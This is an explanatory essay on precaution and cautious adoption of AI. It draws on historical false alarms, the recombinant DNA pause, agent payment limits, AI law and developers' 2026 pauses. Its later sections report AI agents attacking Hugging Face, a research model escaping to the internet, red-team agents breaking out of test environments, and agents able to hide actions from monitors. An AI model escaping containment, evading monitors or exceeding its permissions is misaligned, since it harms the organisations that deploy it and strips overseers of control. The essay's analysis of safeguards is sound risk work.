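|---|---|---|
| Scientists still disagree or lack evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Fears that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution could create another risk | 6 | Removing nitrites from cured meat |
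| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four out of 88 is less than 5 percent, but this isn't the rate at which precaution proves mistaken, because the 88 cases are not a sample of all precautions. Critics picked them because they looked like overreactions, which should make false alarms more common than usual. But nobody can complain about a useful invention that they never heard of because regulation prevented it.

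The classification also favours precaution, and Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. If all 32 unresolved cases proved harmless and regulators had acted in each, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 percent of all the cases. A real risk can also lead to an excessive response. Hansen and Tickner count the pesticide DDT as a real risk, but its defenders mainly complain that restricting it allowed more people to die of malaria.

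In two of the four false alarms, the precaution was a new action rather than a restriction on a technology. In 1971 the US government encouraged farmers to plant more corn because it expected a crop disease to return in force. In 1976 it decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at a single base. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, which was at least five times as common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee didn't seriously discuss this. Precaution can also cause harm when it means acting quickly against a feared disaster, for instance by rushing out AI to defend against other AI.

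A precaution that works can look like a false alarm, because the harm doesn't happen. Hansen and Tickner's list includes the ozone layer because some critics called fears about it exaggerated, but in 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying it. Hansen and Tickner partly avoid mistaking successful precautions for false alarms by asking whether the activity was dangerous, not whether anyone was hurt. That will be difficult to judge for AI. If governments restricted it and no catastrophe followed, supporters would credit the restrictions and opponents would say there had never been any danger.

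The source of a warning also matters. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a study by Alan Mazur of Syracuse University of 31 health scares from 1948 to 1971, which were old enough for science to have settled many of them. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen campaigners. This is a modest reason to take warnings from leading AI researchers seriously. But AI researchers are predicting the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built, whereas Mazur's scientists mostly had measurements of an existing substance.

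### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared accidentally creating a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments the group found most worrying. The signatories included leaders of the field, who would have to give up some of their own work. By contrast, most people who signed the 2023 call for a pause in AI training didn't run the companies they were asking to stop.

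Researchers appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with containment that matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, and researchers agreed not to do the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much American biology, turned these principles into binding rules for its grant holders.

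The rules could be a nuisance. In 1978 a Harvard team had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England to work on the gene for human insulin. Meanwhile, researchers tested whether the danger was real. In one experiment, they put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The Institutes began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments within a few years. American regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria in 1982.

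The pause succeeded partly because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. Scientists could also sort experiments by risk and study the feared harm on a small scale. They expected to revise the rules, so an exaggerated fear caused only a few years of inconvenience.

Some of these conditions hold for AI in 2026. Only a few companies build the most powerful systems, and OpenAI's decision to withhold its new model shows that voluntary restraint is still possible. But customers and investors fund these companies, so no public body can stop their work by refusing a grant. A company that pauses may also lose customers to a rival, whereas a biologist in 1974 mostly risked losing credit for a discovery.

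Containment is also weaker for AI than for modified bacteria. A crippled bacterium dies if it escapes the laboratory, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face could operate outside their test environment. Biologists could also find out within a few years whether modified bacteria infected mice, whereas no experiment on today's AI can settle how a superintelligence would behave.

Even in biology, the pause didn't bind everyone. The Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme in the same years, and later used genetic engineering in it. Asilomar also never had to prevent a disaster, since the feared accidents turned out to be very unlikely. The episode is good evidence that scientists can pause research and resume it without losing much, but it doesn't show that a voluntary pause would hold if the danger were real and the profits enormous.

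### Can history supply the odds?

The record is most useful for judging how much people will lose through restraint and how long the restraint will last. People lose little when they have a good substitute for what they give up, as they did with lead in petrol, and much more when they need the product for heat or light. Restraint can also continue after the reasons for it have gone. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, and many shoppers still avoided irradiated food after scientific reviews had found it safe. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, the body that made the rules also collected evidence and loosened the rules.

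The record of earlier technologies doesn't give a probability that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe. Suppose we list 100 important technologies since the steam engine, none of which has caused human extinction. If each had carried a 3 percent risk, the chance of surviving all of them would have been about 5 percent, so the average risk was probably below 3 percent. But this estimate depends on which technologies belong on the list, and superintelligence might resemble electricity, nuclear weapons or none of the hundred. Also, only survivors can make such a list, so it would show no human extinctions however dangerous the technologies were.

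## What does cautious adoption consist of?

Adopting AI in stages, within limits and reversibly takes effort, and how much effort each use deserves depends on what could go wrong. A firm that treats every AI tool as a threat will waste effort on harmless tools and may have little left for the dangerous ones.

### Five questions to ask about any use

1. How bad is the worst plausible failure, and who would suffer from it?
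2. Could we stop using the system, and how long would that take?
3. What can the system read, change, spend or send?
4. What will we learn from using it, and would we notice if it failed?
5. What do we lose by waiting?

People can estimate, without forecasting superintelligence, how severe an AI tool's worst failure would be and how hard it would be to stop using the tool. If the worst failure is mild and stopping is easy, they can start using it. If the failure would be severe and stopping would be hard, they should begin with a small trial or leave the decisions to humans, even if they expect large gains. Reliance grows with time, so they should reassess every year how hard stopping would be, especially for tools that work well.

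A housing association might want a chatbot to draft letters to tenants. The worst plausible failure is a false statement in a letter, which an employee can catch before posting the letter. The chatbot can't send anything, and the staff could go back to writing their own letters tomorrow. If they waited, they would lose a few hours a week and learn nothing. They can start today, as long as somebody reads each letter and nobody pastes tenants' private details into a free chatbot.

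### An agent with access to the accounts

The association might next want an agent that pays its suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote, describes how such an agent could go wrong. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have made the changes and approvals.

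The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Organisations should increase an agent's independence gradually and be able to return to an earlier version. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the logs of its actions. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

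Taken literally, this advice would keep the agent away from the accounts altogether. A less strict version would let it prepare payments for a person to release. If the association wants to let the agent make payments itself, it can cap what the agent spends. If the bank blocks the agent's payments above a total of $2,000 a day and an employee checks the account every week, the agent can pay out at most $14,000 before anyone looks, whether because of a mistake, a thief or some aim of its own. The bank has to enforce the limit, because an agent may ignore one in its instructions. The limit doesn't protect the tenants' records, so the agent shouldn't have access to those. These precautions are meant for today's agents, not far more capable ones.

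A short trial can miss rare mistakes. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 payments, a trial of 100 payments has a 90 percent chance of showing none. The association would need about 3,000 payments for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

### Benefits offices and power grids

A benefits office that automates its decisions can repeat one mistake on a very large scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a crude averaging formula rather than AI, unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. People complained for years before the government stopped it in 2019, so getting officials to act on the failure was harder than noticing it.

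An office could reasonably let AI approve straightforward claims while a person decides every refusal and every demand for repayment. A wrong approval costs the office money it can budget for, but a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay the rent.

Failures in a power grid can spread within minutes. In August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working without the operators noticing, which contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. An AI system for running a grid should therefore start by making recommendations that nobody acts on, so that engineers can compare them with what the operators did. If the system later controls any part of the grid, the operators should regularly practise running that part without it.

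The superintelligence argument is also stronger here than for letters, because a country would find it very hard to switch off AI that distributed its electricity or paid its pensions.

### When is a pilot better than waiting?

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Suppose full deployment has a one-time, unrecoverable cost of 12. Today's AI would earn the firm 6 this year, and next year's AI will be worth either 8 or 20, with equal probability. A pilot costs 1 and earns nothing this year, but makes the firm 25 percent better at using AI next year.

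Full use teaches the firm just as much. However, the firm will have built its systems around this year's AI, so it benefits from only a share ρ of next year's improvement. The expected values are

waiting = 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 4

pilot = 0.5 × (1.25 × 20 − 12) − 1 = 5.5

full use now = 6 − 12 + 1.25 × (6 + 8ρ) = 1.5 + 10ρ

The pilot is best if ρ is below 0.4, so a firm that would have to rebuild everything to replace its AI model should start with a pilot, while one that can easily switch models should use AI fully now. Waiting would be better than piloting if the pilot cost more than 2.5, so a pilot has to teach the firm something it can use later.

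Faster progress can be a reason to commit later. If next year's AI will be worth 12 or 24 instead of 8 or 20, the pilot is best up to a ρ of about 0.53, because a firm that commits now misses more of the improvement.

The model includes only the firm's own profit, so a pilot that is good for the firm may still be too large for the people it could harm. But being able to replace an AI system easily also helps with safety, because the firm can drop one that turns out to be dangerous.

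### Keeping skills and a fallback

A plan for working without AI is worth little until somebody has tried it. The clinic whose ten doctors see 30 more patients a day with an AI note-taker could work without it one day a month. It would lose 360 appointments a year, about 5 percent of the 7,500 it gains, but it would find out whether its doctors can still write good notes and whether the billing software accepts them. One day a month may not be enough to preserve the skill, but the clinic would at least notice the loss while some of its staff still remembered how to do the work.

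Individuals can do something similar. A translator can write one first draft a week without AI. A trainee could attempt each task before consulting the AI, and ask it for hints instead of answers.

### What the law asks of people who use AI

The EU's AI Act mostly concerns AI suppliers, but it also puts duties on organisations that use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk. These include deciding who gets public benefits and keeping electricity supplies safe. Drafting letters and paying invoices usually don't count as high-risk.

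Organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee the systems and keep logs for at least six months. If a system seems dangerous, they must stop using it and report it. A benefits office must also assess in advance how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. European data-protection law still restricts important decisions that machines make alone.

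In the United States, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but it applies to large developers and places no duties on a clinic or a housing association. State duties on users are narrower. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that also covered lending and housing, but postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

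Lawmakers wrote these duties mainly to prevent discrimination and ordinary errors. The duties don't require a hospital or benefits office to show that it could manage without AI, although premise 4 makes this important. Since January 2025, EU banks have had to plan how they would leave any technology supplier they depend on for important work. Extending that rule to public services that rely on AI would be a modest step, and useful even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

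### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work in 2026 but kept selling their existing products.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It also tightened its monitoring, and staff must now pause any activity that appears to have crossed a critical security boundary if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it covers.

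This didn't prevent another failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. This pause lasted only 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The teams found previously unknown flaws, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, without internet access.

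METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported later that month that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

The pauses therefore changed OpenAI's security more than its pace. Withholding a model in the autumn didn't delay the company's releases for long either. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

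Anthropic was slower to act, but its delay was longer. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI was advancing faster than researchers could learn to understand and control it. In a second part on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He considers this "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

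Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, but UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If that is right, the delay's effect could last longer than six weeks.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this, because only the company knew the original date and only it decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The article concedes that Anthropic mentioned the delay in its investor filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the date probably did move.

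Amodei's answer to this kind of objection is to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. He wants American law to require this of every leading laboratory. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also agreed to some form of it. Such evaluators could confirm whether a pause had happened, as long as the company couldn't stop them from publishing their findings.

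### Letters and promises

More than 1,100 people who work in AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to press reports that The AI Daily Brief collected. The letter differs from the 2023 call for a pause because many of its signatories would have to slow their own work. But an employer can endorse it without changing anything, since it asks the government to act first.

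There is also little public sign so far that the voluntary White House accord has changed what its signatories do. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times calls the accord a useful start and says Congress should go further, for example by requiring companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially. Such a requirement would be more useful than another promise because a company that hid an incident would be breaking the law.

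### Proposals to slow development

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and people could raise the limits as safeguards improved. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

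OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI also did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

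The AI Futures Project has suggested four ways to pace a leading laboratory, which Gan summarises:

- The laboratory temporarily stops improving its models and uses all its computing power to serve customers.
- It reserves minimum shares of its computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- It does its AI research only with models that are at least nine months old.
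- It keeps the existential risk it creates below a limit, for example 1 percent a month, according to outside assessors.

Anthropic has adopted a much weaker form of the third idea. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts as safety research.

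The risk limit of 1 percent a month is less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at the limit for 18 months would have a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of three such companies would cause one is 42 percent. Over ten years, the chance for a single company would be 70 percent. If development takes a decade, the risk has to be far below the limit for most of that time.

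The AI Futures Project's latest proposal, described in Axios' *First look*, is to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies would publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Neither government has agreed to this. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six people who wrote the proposal, said it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. During such a delay, clinics could keep using today's AI and would have many more years to learn how to do so safely.

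### What people want and what they do

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But the number of people using ChatGPT has kept growing since then.

The two are consistent, just as drivers can support a lower speed limit while driving at the current one. However, the survey is weak evidence of how much people would sacrifice, because accepting a longer wait for a particular medicine is much harder than supporting slower progress in general.

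### Where caution can go wrong

Cautious measures can easily become a formality. Suppose a company's agent proposes 400 payments a day and an employee has to approve each one. At 30 seconds each, this takes more than three hours, and by the afternoon she will probably be clicking "approve" without reading. If she checked only the 20 riskiest payments, she could spend ten minutes on each in the same total time. The six security agencies similarly reserve human approval for actions that have a high impact or in which a mistake would be serious.

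Rules can also burden small organizations most. A security review that costs $20,000 comes to $2 per employee for a company with 10,000 staff and $2,000 per employee for a company with ten. Many of the agencies' recommendations, such as running several independent monitoring systems, are unrealistic for a business whose owner also looks after its computers.

Suppliers could do much of this work once for all their customers. They could sell agents with low spending limits, narrow permissions and an obvious way to stop them, as the Australian Signals Directorate also recommended in July. OpenAI's dots already ask users to confirm every payment, which is a sensible default. Suppliers would be unwise to switch the agents on by default in workplaces that never asked for them.

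The most serious limit of cautious adoption is that careful users may have no effect on the most advanced AI. Even a leading laboratory that slows down can't make the others do the same. While Anthropic was delaying its next training run, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's new Gemini Neon was winning praise. A careful hospital has far less influence, but it can protect its patients from ordinary failures, and it could stay open if a government later had to shut down a dangerous system.
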